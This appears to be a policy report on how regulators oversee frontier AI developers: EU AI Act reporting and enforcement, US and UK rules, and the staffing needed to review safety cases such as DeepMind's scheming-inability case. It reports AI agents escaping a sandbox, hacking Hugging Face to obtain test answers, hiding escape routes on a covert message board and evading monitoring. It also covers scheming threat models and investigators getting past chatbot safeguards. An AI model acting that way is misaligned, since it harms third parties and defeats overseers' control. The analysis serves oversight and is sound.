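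The archived pages show whether a site had a "reject" button, but not whether it worked. An authority that punishes sites for missing buttons may get more buttons that do nothing, unless it also clicks the buttons to test them, as the ICO did.

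## What AI developers must report and what regulators can demand

The ICO could test 1,000 websites because anyone can visit them. But only the company knows most of what matters about a frontier AI model, such as how it behaved in testing or how well the company guards it. A regulator's knowledge therefore depends on what the law requires the company to disclose, and on what the regulator can demand if that is not enough.

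### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft.

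The detail is in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. It is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A company that follows the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report, which covers:

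- what the model can do, how the company trained it and how the company uses it, including to develop or oversee other models
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold
- how it identified and analysed the risks, and what safeguards it chose
- its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
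- any reports by outside evaluators
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

A model report includes the reasons for accepting the risks, which makes it much like a safety case. Its random samples are also valuable because they let the AI Office form its own view of a few results, whereas a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) does not have to include any raw evidence.

The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more working days, provided it sends an interim version explaining why it is going ahead. It must revise the report if something seriously undermines the reasoning in it. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

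Nobody has to approve the report. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the Code's rule that a company may proceed only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the company itself decides this. As under the GDPR, the company does not wait for the regulator's answer before proceeding, though the AI Office can object later.

The Code fixes one weakness of the DPIA, because the company sends its model report to the AI Office whatever risk rating it chooses. The company still has a reason to rate the risk as acceptable, since otherwise it should not release the model, but doing so no longer keeps the assessment from the regulator.

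It is uncertain how well companies will perform these duties. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, whatever risk their models pose. By August 2026, many had published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A weak argument in a model report is harder to spot than a missing summary.

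### What the Commission can do with a report

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could ask companies for information but could not compel them to provide it. It now has four powers, which it exercises as part of the European Commission:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
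- Article 93 lets it order a company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for those failures. The 1% figure appears elsewhere in the Act, for misleading national authorities.

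Lawyers also disagree about Article 93. It expressly allows the AI Office to restrict models from the European market, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot do this. He argued more convincingly that an order may not achieve much if the model is still available on the internet. Once a developer has let people download a model, a recall will not delete their copies.

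Before using Article 92 or 93, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such commitments resemble the FTC's settlements with Google and Facebook, and their wording will matter just as much. If they let a company write and later revise its own safety standard, the company could answer criticism the way Facebook did over the device makers.

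Christoph reports that the Commission has also said it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code and send more requests for information to those that do not. Choosing whom to check this way takes little effort and rewards signing. But a signature is only a promise, as a Safe Harbor certification was, and does not prove anything about a particular model.

### The United States and the UK

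Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models inside the company, and regularly send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. No state agency approves these documents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

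SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

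New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has gone further by making both the development and the release of a model triggers for regulation, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still arise when a developer deploys a model.

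The US federal government has come closest to requiring permission. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next month, after a delay the government had requested. That request did not amount to licensing, and the accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September is voluntary.

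The FTC, which wrote the Facebook orders, doesn't approve models either, but it can demand documents. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). State laws may help the FTC, because a safety framework that California makes a company publish also contains public promises, which the FTC can compare with what the company did.

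The UK has no equivalent reporting law. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release when developers agree to give it access. It cannot order a company to provide a document or hold back a model. Its staff may still learn more from using a model than a regulator would from reading a report, and Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests that led developers to fix safety problems. But the company decides whether to give access, for how long and to which version.

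| | What the developer provides | Recipient | Must anyone approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model report and reports of serious incidents | AI Office | No |
| California | Framework and release reports; summaries of internal risk; incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Framework; incident reports | The public; new state office | No |
| US federal government | Documents demanded in an investigation | FTC | No, although a separate order provides for reviews before release |
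| UK | Access to the model, by agreement | AI Security Institute | No |

### Agents that escaped from tests

The EU's new powers were first tested almost immediately. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and the agent system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

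Two OpenAI employees gave a fuller account at a security conference in August, which Küsters describes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP. They said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test they were taking. Copies of the model, running in what should have been separate tests, had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a message board and used it to share ways out of the sandbox. OpenAI found the board and shut it down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

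The monitoring system that should have caught this behaviour missed it. Staff learned of it about two months later, when heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. They may have seen an earlier sign. Huxiu reports that security experts found the team had noticed unusual communication during tests in May and let training continue.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. MLex reported that another incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked a German website, came to light around the end of August.

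A scientific panel set up by the United Nations examined the Hugging Face breach and thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

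A self-assessment would probably have missed this fault, because managers who believed the sandbox was secure would have said so in a model report. The AI Office would have needed to test the sandbox or read the models' logs to find it. Hugging Face caught the intrusion because it was the victim, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that almost everything else known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

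### The first EU requests

Press reports date the EU's requests for information to late August or to October. There were two rounds.

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its powers took effect, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described them to Euractiv that week. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators' access and how they monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some later reports combined the two groups, making it sound as if the AI Office had questioned 30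 companies about systemic risk.

Virkkunen did not say which companies were on the August list. She said the list left out some companies because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August questions.

In its October requests to the two companies, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The AI Act's scientific panel met Virkkunen on 9 October and has since contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

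Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The same day, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that her office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Those were the topics of the earlier round in August, so she may have been describing that round, which would explain some of the confusion over dates.

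In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not accused either company of breaking the law. According to Bloomberg's sources, it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The UK's case against Snap also began with an informal request that failed, but in that case Snap had refused to send its DPIA. OpenAI and Anthropic did send documents, but a company that volunteers documents chooses what they cover, and these did not tell the regulator enough.

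Even with a formal request, the AI Office depends on the companies to list each time a model escaped, and they can list only the escapes they noticed. Evaluating the model under Article 92 would not reveal the escapes they missed, because a test in December does not show what an earlier version did in May. To find those, the AI Office would need the original logs, which it can request under Article 91, and people to read them.

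According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the scientific panel warned that many incidents may go unreported. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may bring in some of what the companies leave out.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model on the market or puts it into service. Both companies were testing when their agents escaped, so the Commission may have no case.

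Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and he thinks a model that escapes from a test has not been put into service. Küsters also thinks testing is probably exempt, and adds that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market. The AI Office would then have no clear way to learn about the most dangerous tests, because companies run those before release. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, but this doesn't show that OpenAI accepts that it was required to.

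There are several arguments on the other side:

- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, MLex notes. An agent loose on the internet is certainly in the real world, but the rule seems to be about tests that a developer means to run there.
- A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. But the exemption ends when a company supplies a model, and causing damage is not the same as supplying one.
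- Using a model internally may count as placing it on the market, the Commission told MLex. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover AI systems a company supplies for its own use in the EU. Yet Pistillo would still exempt tests that take place before such use begins.
- One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Other accounts describe the models as unreleased, but OpenAI used more than one.

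The last argument looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on treating an escape as a product launch. Once a company puts a model on the market, its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including its development. A breach during testing can then be evidence that the company assessed the risk badly. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. But this argument would not cover a model that the company never releases.

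The Commission plans to judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption does cover escaped models.

Under a broad exemption, the AI Office could see how a company describes a finished model but might have no right to ask what happened while the company was building it.

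### One regulator instead of 27

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, rather than leaving frontier models to 27 national authorities. Supporters of this design argue that it avoids a basic weakness of the GDPR.

*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) makes this case by comparing the two laws. Under the GDPR, authorities interpreted the rules differently and punished companies at very different rates. They imposed 2,208 fines between May 2018 and May 2021, about half of them in Germany, Spain and Italy. Seven authorities each imposed fewer than ten, including those of Ireland and Luxembourg, where many American technology companies have their European base. This gave companies a reason to consider the regulator when choosing where to locate their main establishment.

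Zhou's main example is a dispute over Meta. In 2018 the company changed its terms of service and argued that targeted advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. Ireland's authority was ready to accept this, but other authorities objected and the EDPB overruled it. Ireland eventually fined Meta €390 million. A single regulator would have avoided the dispute, and companies could not have chosen a country with a friendlier one.

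The argument is sound but incomplete. A frontier developer cannot escape the AI Office by moving its headquarters from Dublin to Luxembourg, and the AI Office did not have to wait for a lead authority before questioning OpenAI. The office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect.

The Commission also moved quickly under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, opening a case against X within months. But Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, so a central regulator that opens cases sooner may not finish them sooner.

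But the EU also gives up the check used in the Meta case, where the other national authorities corrected what they saw as a lenient decision. No other regulator can overrule the AI Office if it is too lenient with a developer. Companies can challenge its decisions in court, but a company that benefits from leniency will not. The GDPR also requires national authorities to be independent of government, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, which is responsible for the EU's trade and industrial policy.

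Central enforcement also covers only part of the AI Act. National authorities enforce most of the rest, including the rules for high-risk systems. Spain has created one authority for this, while Finland has proposed using ten existing ones. National authorities lack the GDPR's one-stop shop, so Zhou expects some of the old inconsistency to return. If a recruitment tool is built on a frontier model, the AI Office could check the model while a national authority checks the tool.

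In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. That would reduce the overlap but add to the AI Office's work.

Zhou was a law student writing before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, so the comparison is a prediction of how central enforcement will work. It is convincing on consistency but weaker on capacity. A staff shortage in Dublin delays the cases that Ireland leads, while the other 26 authorities continue with theirs. If the AI Office is short of staff, as Christoph believes, every case against a frontier developer is delayed.

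## How much work one AI safety case takes to check

Whether the AI Office has enough staff depends largely on how long it takes to check one safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recorded how long they took to review a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

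Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months checking the safety case, a total of about 78 working days, or about four months of full-time work for one person. They came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance groups, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI. They had little contact with the developer, DeepMind. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and they gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

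### DeepMind's argument

The safety case deals with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini had no such aims, which would have been much harder. It argued that the model could not do severe harm even if it had them:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
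2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on DeepMind's tests show.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and the words keep the same meaning throughout. A reviewer has to ask what "severe harm" means, whether a model needs both abilities to cause it, and whether the tests show that Gemini lacks one of them. Only the last question requires much knowledge of the tests. A careful reader can make progress on the first two using only the published text.

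### How the reviewers worked

The team first studied safety cases in general and Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging them that Bloomfield had helped to develop. Each reviewer then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on the same few. After that they divided up the work:

- **Scope:** they asked which decision the safety case supported and which risks it covered.
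- **System:** they wrote their own description of the model and its surroundings.
- **Routes to harm:** they brainstormed ways in which the model could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
- **Logic:** two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, listed every doubt that could defeat a step, and then criticised each other's lists.
- **Evidence:** they judged how strongly DeepMind's sources and test results supported its claims, and looked for counterexamples.
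- **Counter-arguments:** they wrote three structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model.

On the first reading, the six reviewers between them noticed many of the problems they later analysed in detail, and they could see that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. Some later steps were less productive. Two reviewers who tried to grade the evidence formally found that this forced them to think carefully, but that the grades themselves were "not directly useful".

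### Undefined terms and unclear scope

DeepMind's paper never defines "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind wrote that society should decide whether a particular harm counts as severe. Barrett and colleagues answered that the company must still say what scale of harm it had in mind, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

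It is also unclear whether DeepMind used "the model" to mean the language model alone or the model with memory, software tools and safeguards attached. A model that only answers questions has far fewer ways to do harm than one that can edit a company's code.

The setting is just as vague. DeepMind wrote that the safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so deployment across the company would add many more routes to harm.

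The claim in the paper's text also differs from the one in its diagram. In the text, the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, while the claim in the diagram is that it could not cause severe harm, with no "almost" and no mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind chose the broader version deliberately because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But that version could also cover misuse and honest mistakes, and they could not tell whether DeepMind meant to include those.

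Barrett and colleagues also could not establish what the safety case was for. Google's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests it played a part in the release, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its work on misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues applied the standards for a release decision, and faulted DeepMind for having no structured record of hazards, no numerical risk targets and no estimate of the risk that remained. If DeepMind intended only a research paper, those standards were too strict. The purpose of a model report would be clear to the AI Office, because a company writes one to justify a release.

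DeepMind expected the safety case to apply to the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that the company would spend those months improving planning, creativity and awareness, which make a model more useful but also better at scheming. They wanted DeepMind to state in advance which observations would invalidate the safety case.

The time limit is also a problem for regulators, because a team that began on the day of publication and worked at the same pace would finish one month before the safety case expired.

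### A premise that rests on an analogy

DeepMind based its premise about stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, with no worked examples or case studies.

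Faulty software can cause serious damage without anyone acting stealthily, as two incidents show. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the fault reached a powerful system because ordinary checks failed to stop it.

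These examples are weaker than they appear. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is still a problem for DeepMind's argument, because a model attempting sabotage could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake, and oversight sometimes misses those. A better counterexample would have been an ordinary employee who deliberately caused damage on that scale. The premise is therefore unproven, but the reviewers have not refuted it.

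The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which DeepMind itself had pointed out. AI systems work faster than employees and on a larger scale. Many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more than people have time to check.

The premise also makes the safety case depend on oversight, not just on the model. DeepMind presents an argument from inability, in which the model is safe because it lacks certain skills. But how much skill it needs to cause harm depends on how closely people watch it, and a clumsy model could succeed where monitoring is poor. DeepMind did not describe the oversight in enough detail for anyone to judge it.

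Support for the other half of the premise is also thin. DeepMind cited two sources for the view that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues thought these showed only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They rated the test results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in real use.

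One route to harm that the reviewers describe involves two models. A model already in use weakens the company's safety work, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits that weakness. Separate safety cases for the two models could easily miss this, because neither model causes the harm alone.

Even so, the reviewers considered DeepMind's safety case clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, and blamed its gaps on the field's immaturity. DeepMind had written down the weak premise, so the reviewers could find it and had more to criticise than they would have had in a vaguer document.

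### Would a regulator need four person-months?

One review can't establish an average, and a regulator's staff might work faster. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before and spent some of the time learning how. The team also had to reconstruct material that DeepMind didn't supply, such as the description of the system and the routes to harm. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for what was missing. The AI Office can do that because it can order a company to hand over documents.

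Other differences would make a regulator's review longer. The four person-months covered one round of comments, with no time for DeepMind to reply and the reviewers to answer. The team read published documents, and its list of steps does not include running tests on Gemini. The safety case also addressed only scheming, one part of what the EU calls loss of control.

Four person-months is therefore a reasonable first guess for reading one argument closely. Checking the evidence behind it would take longer.

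### Who could do the work

The AI Office has grown quickly from a small base. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200.

By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commissioner Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in July, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times report of about 40. The safety and compliance units together have 71 people, according to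 Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The EU AI Office has hired more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have made about 160, but Virkkunen said in her later answer that the office had "more than 140".

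When Transformer's report came out, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had taken the job.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the EU's AI Office. Transformer found jobs there advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

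Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff during 2027. The Commission may still postpone or cancel the posts, depending on the budget. The recruits would include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so not all of them could review a technical argument.

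A new legal officer's first contract at the AI Office lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most. The first nine months are probation, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026). The AI Office may therefore lose people just as they become good at the work, as data protection authorities do when their specialists leave for the private sector.

The office can also use outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help the office assess the risks of general-purpose models. Assuming a person-month costs €20,000, this would buy about 450 person-months in total, roughly as much as the safety unit works in a year. If each of the 60 members of the office's scientific panel gave one day a month, they would add 36 person-months a year, enough for nine reviews like the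 one of DeepMind's safety case.

The UK has more people to examine models. In August 2025 its AI Security Institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. The institute pays more than the civil service usually does, and many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly any nationality. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

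California's Office of Emergency Services has less to read because it receives summaries, but these may leave out the kind of reasoning that took Barrett and colleagues so long to examine.

### A year of reviews

A rough estimate shows how far the AI Office's staff would stretch. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Reviewers:** 40 people, about the size of the safety unit, who do nothing but review safety cases.
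- **Working year:** 10.5 months each, after holidays.
- **Developers:** ten.
- **New models:** six a year from each developer.
- **Safety cases:** four for each model, one for each of the main risks that the European Commission names in its call for staff. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
- **Effort:** four person-months for each safety case, as in the DeepMind review.

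The number of reviewers is close to the published counts, and the estimate of effort comes from one real review. The numbers of developers and models are round guesses.

The unit's 40 staff would each work 10.5 months a year, which gives 420 person-months. The developers would produce 10 × 6 × 4 = 240 safety cases. Each would take 4 person-months to check, or 960 person-months in total. The unit could therefore check 105 of them, or 44%. Checking all 240 would take 92 people.

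The assumption about reviewers is the most generous, because the unit's staff also test models, investigate incidents and deal with companies. Assuming they spend half their time on reviews might be more realistic. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Person-months needed | Share the unit could check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 44% |
| Staff spend half their time on other duties | 960 | 22% |
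| Three new models per developer instead of six | 480 | 88% |
| Full reviews for one model per developer; one person-month per risk for the other five | 360 | All |
| AI tools halve the time | 480 | 88% |
| Deeper access doubles the time | 1,920 | 22% |
| Deeper access, with full reviews for one model per developer | 720 | 58% |

Reusing earlier reviews would save the most work. The models a developer releases in a given year may differ only modestly, and the developer may defend them all with the same argument and new test results. Assurance 2.0 includes the idea of a library of standard arguments, which reviewers could examine once and then apply to several safety cases. They would still have to check that each argument suited the new model.

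Reusing a safety case is riskiest where models' abilities are improving. A case that argues a model is safe because it lacks a skill can fail as soon as the next model acquires that skill, and a quick review of an update could miss the change. DeepMind's case relied on this kind of argument.

It is a guess that AI tools would halve the checking time. An AI model could quickly list undefined terms and compare each citation with the claim it supports, but someone would have to check the results. The AI Office would also have to choose a model. Sending a developer's confidential safety case to a rival's model would be awkward, and using the developer's own model to review it would be worse.

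Deeper access makes a review take longer but also makes it more useful. A reviewer with internal records no longer has to guess how Google supervises its model, but does have to read the records. An office that judged its staff by the number of reviews they completed would have a reason to avoid deeper access.

The AI Office could also review some safety cases more closely than others. Suppose three reviewers each spent two days on a first reading of every one of the 240 safety cases. At 20 working days to the month, this would take 72 person-months and leave enough time for 87 full reviews. The unit would do 18 fewer full reviews, but it would have read every safety case once. This looks worthwhile, since the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noticed so much on their first reading.

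The timing of reviews would be harder to manage than the yearly total. A team of six working full time could finish a review like the DeepMind one in 13 working days. But if two developers released models in the same week, the office would receive eight safety cases and would need 48 people to review them all at that speed. Some reviews would have to wait while the public was already using the models.

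Outside estimates of the staff needed are higher than the AI Office's present numbers. Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph. If 92 of them reviewed safety cases, 68 would be left for testing, investigations and legal work, so the two figures are compatible. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

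Reviewers' salaries would be small compared with what is at stake. Paying 92 people $120,000 each, the top of the advertised range, would cost about $11 million a year. Doubling their pay would add another $11 million. The Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule seem to be bigger obstacles than the total cost.

### Compared with a privacy authority

By headcount alone, the AI Office is far better staffed than a data protection authority. Ireland's authority has 295 staff and supervises at least 4,218 organisations, or one employee for every 14. If the EU has ten frontier developers to supervise, the safety unit has four people for each, nearly 60 times Ireland's ratio. Even if the two units' 71 people were spread across the roughly 30 companies that received questions about copyright, there would be more than two people for each.

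The workload for each company is also far heavier. On the assumptions above, one developer produces 24 safety cases a year, which would occupy nine reviewers, and the AI Office has about four.

Despite the shortage, every developer would still face regular scrutiny. If the unit shared its 105 reviews equally, each developer could expect ten or eleven a year, far more than almost any organisation can expect from a privacy authority. Developers would know that someone was likely to read some of their safety cases closely, but not which ones.

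In the simple inspection model, the unit has a 0.44 chance (p) of checking a given safety case. With the €20 million penalty and €2 million gain used earlier, each review would need a 23% chance of finding an overstatement for the expected penalty to match the gain, compared with 10% for a regulator that checks everything. The AI Office can therefore make up for some of its missing staff by doing better reviews, unlike the invented regulator with 1,000 firms.

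This advantage depends on the reviewers having time for safety cases. The AI Office also has to handle complaints and whistleblowers' reports, and it is now responsible for AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model and for those built into the largest online platforms. Complaints crowd out inspections at privacy authorities, and these other duties could crowd out safety case reviews in the same way. If they took up half of the safety unit's time, the unit could review about one safety case in five.

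## What evidence a reviewer of an AI system can test

If the AI Office hired enough people to read every safety case closely, they could find holes in the arguments, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. They would still have to find out whether the evidence was true. Their ability to do that would depend on what the developer let them see and whether any test could settle the claim.

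### Four levels of access

A frontier developer's safety case draws on four main kinds of evidence:

- capability tests, which measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software
- behaviour tests, which measure what it does when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task
- records of safeguards, including filters, monitoring and attempts to defeat them
- facts about internal use, such as which staff use the model and what systems it can reach.

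What a reviewer can check about each depends on the level of access.

| | Document alone | Ordinary access to the model | Deeper technical access | Interviews and internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the tests suit the claim | Whether the model can do something the developer says it can't | What it can do without safeguards or after extra training | Whether the developer left out awkward results |
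| Behaviour tests | Whether the scenarios cover the risk | How it behaves in the reviewer's own scenarios | Whether its internal activity suggests deception | How it behaved in real use |
| Safeguards | Whether each risk has a safeguard | Whether the public version blocks harmful requests | Which safeguard fails, and how often | Whether the safeguards ran all year and staff acted on alerts |
| Internal use | Whether the account is consistent | Almost nothing | Very little | Who used the model, and with what permissions |

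A document can mislead a careful reader without contradicting itself. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a changelog clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. Someone with only the first version would have had little chance of noticing this limit.

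A reviewer with only ordinary access can disprove some claims about safeguards. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) reports that safeguards on all four reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but that GAO got past them and obtained usable help with planning an attack from each platform in under 12 hours. A failed attempt would have been much weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because the investigators might have run out of ideas.

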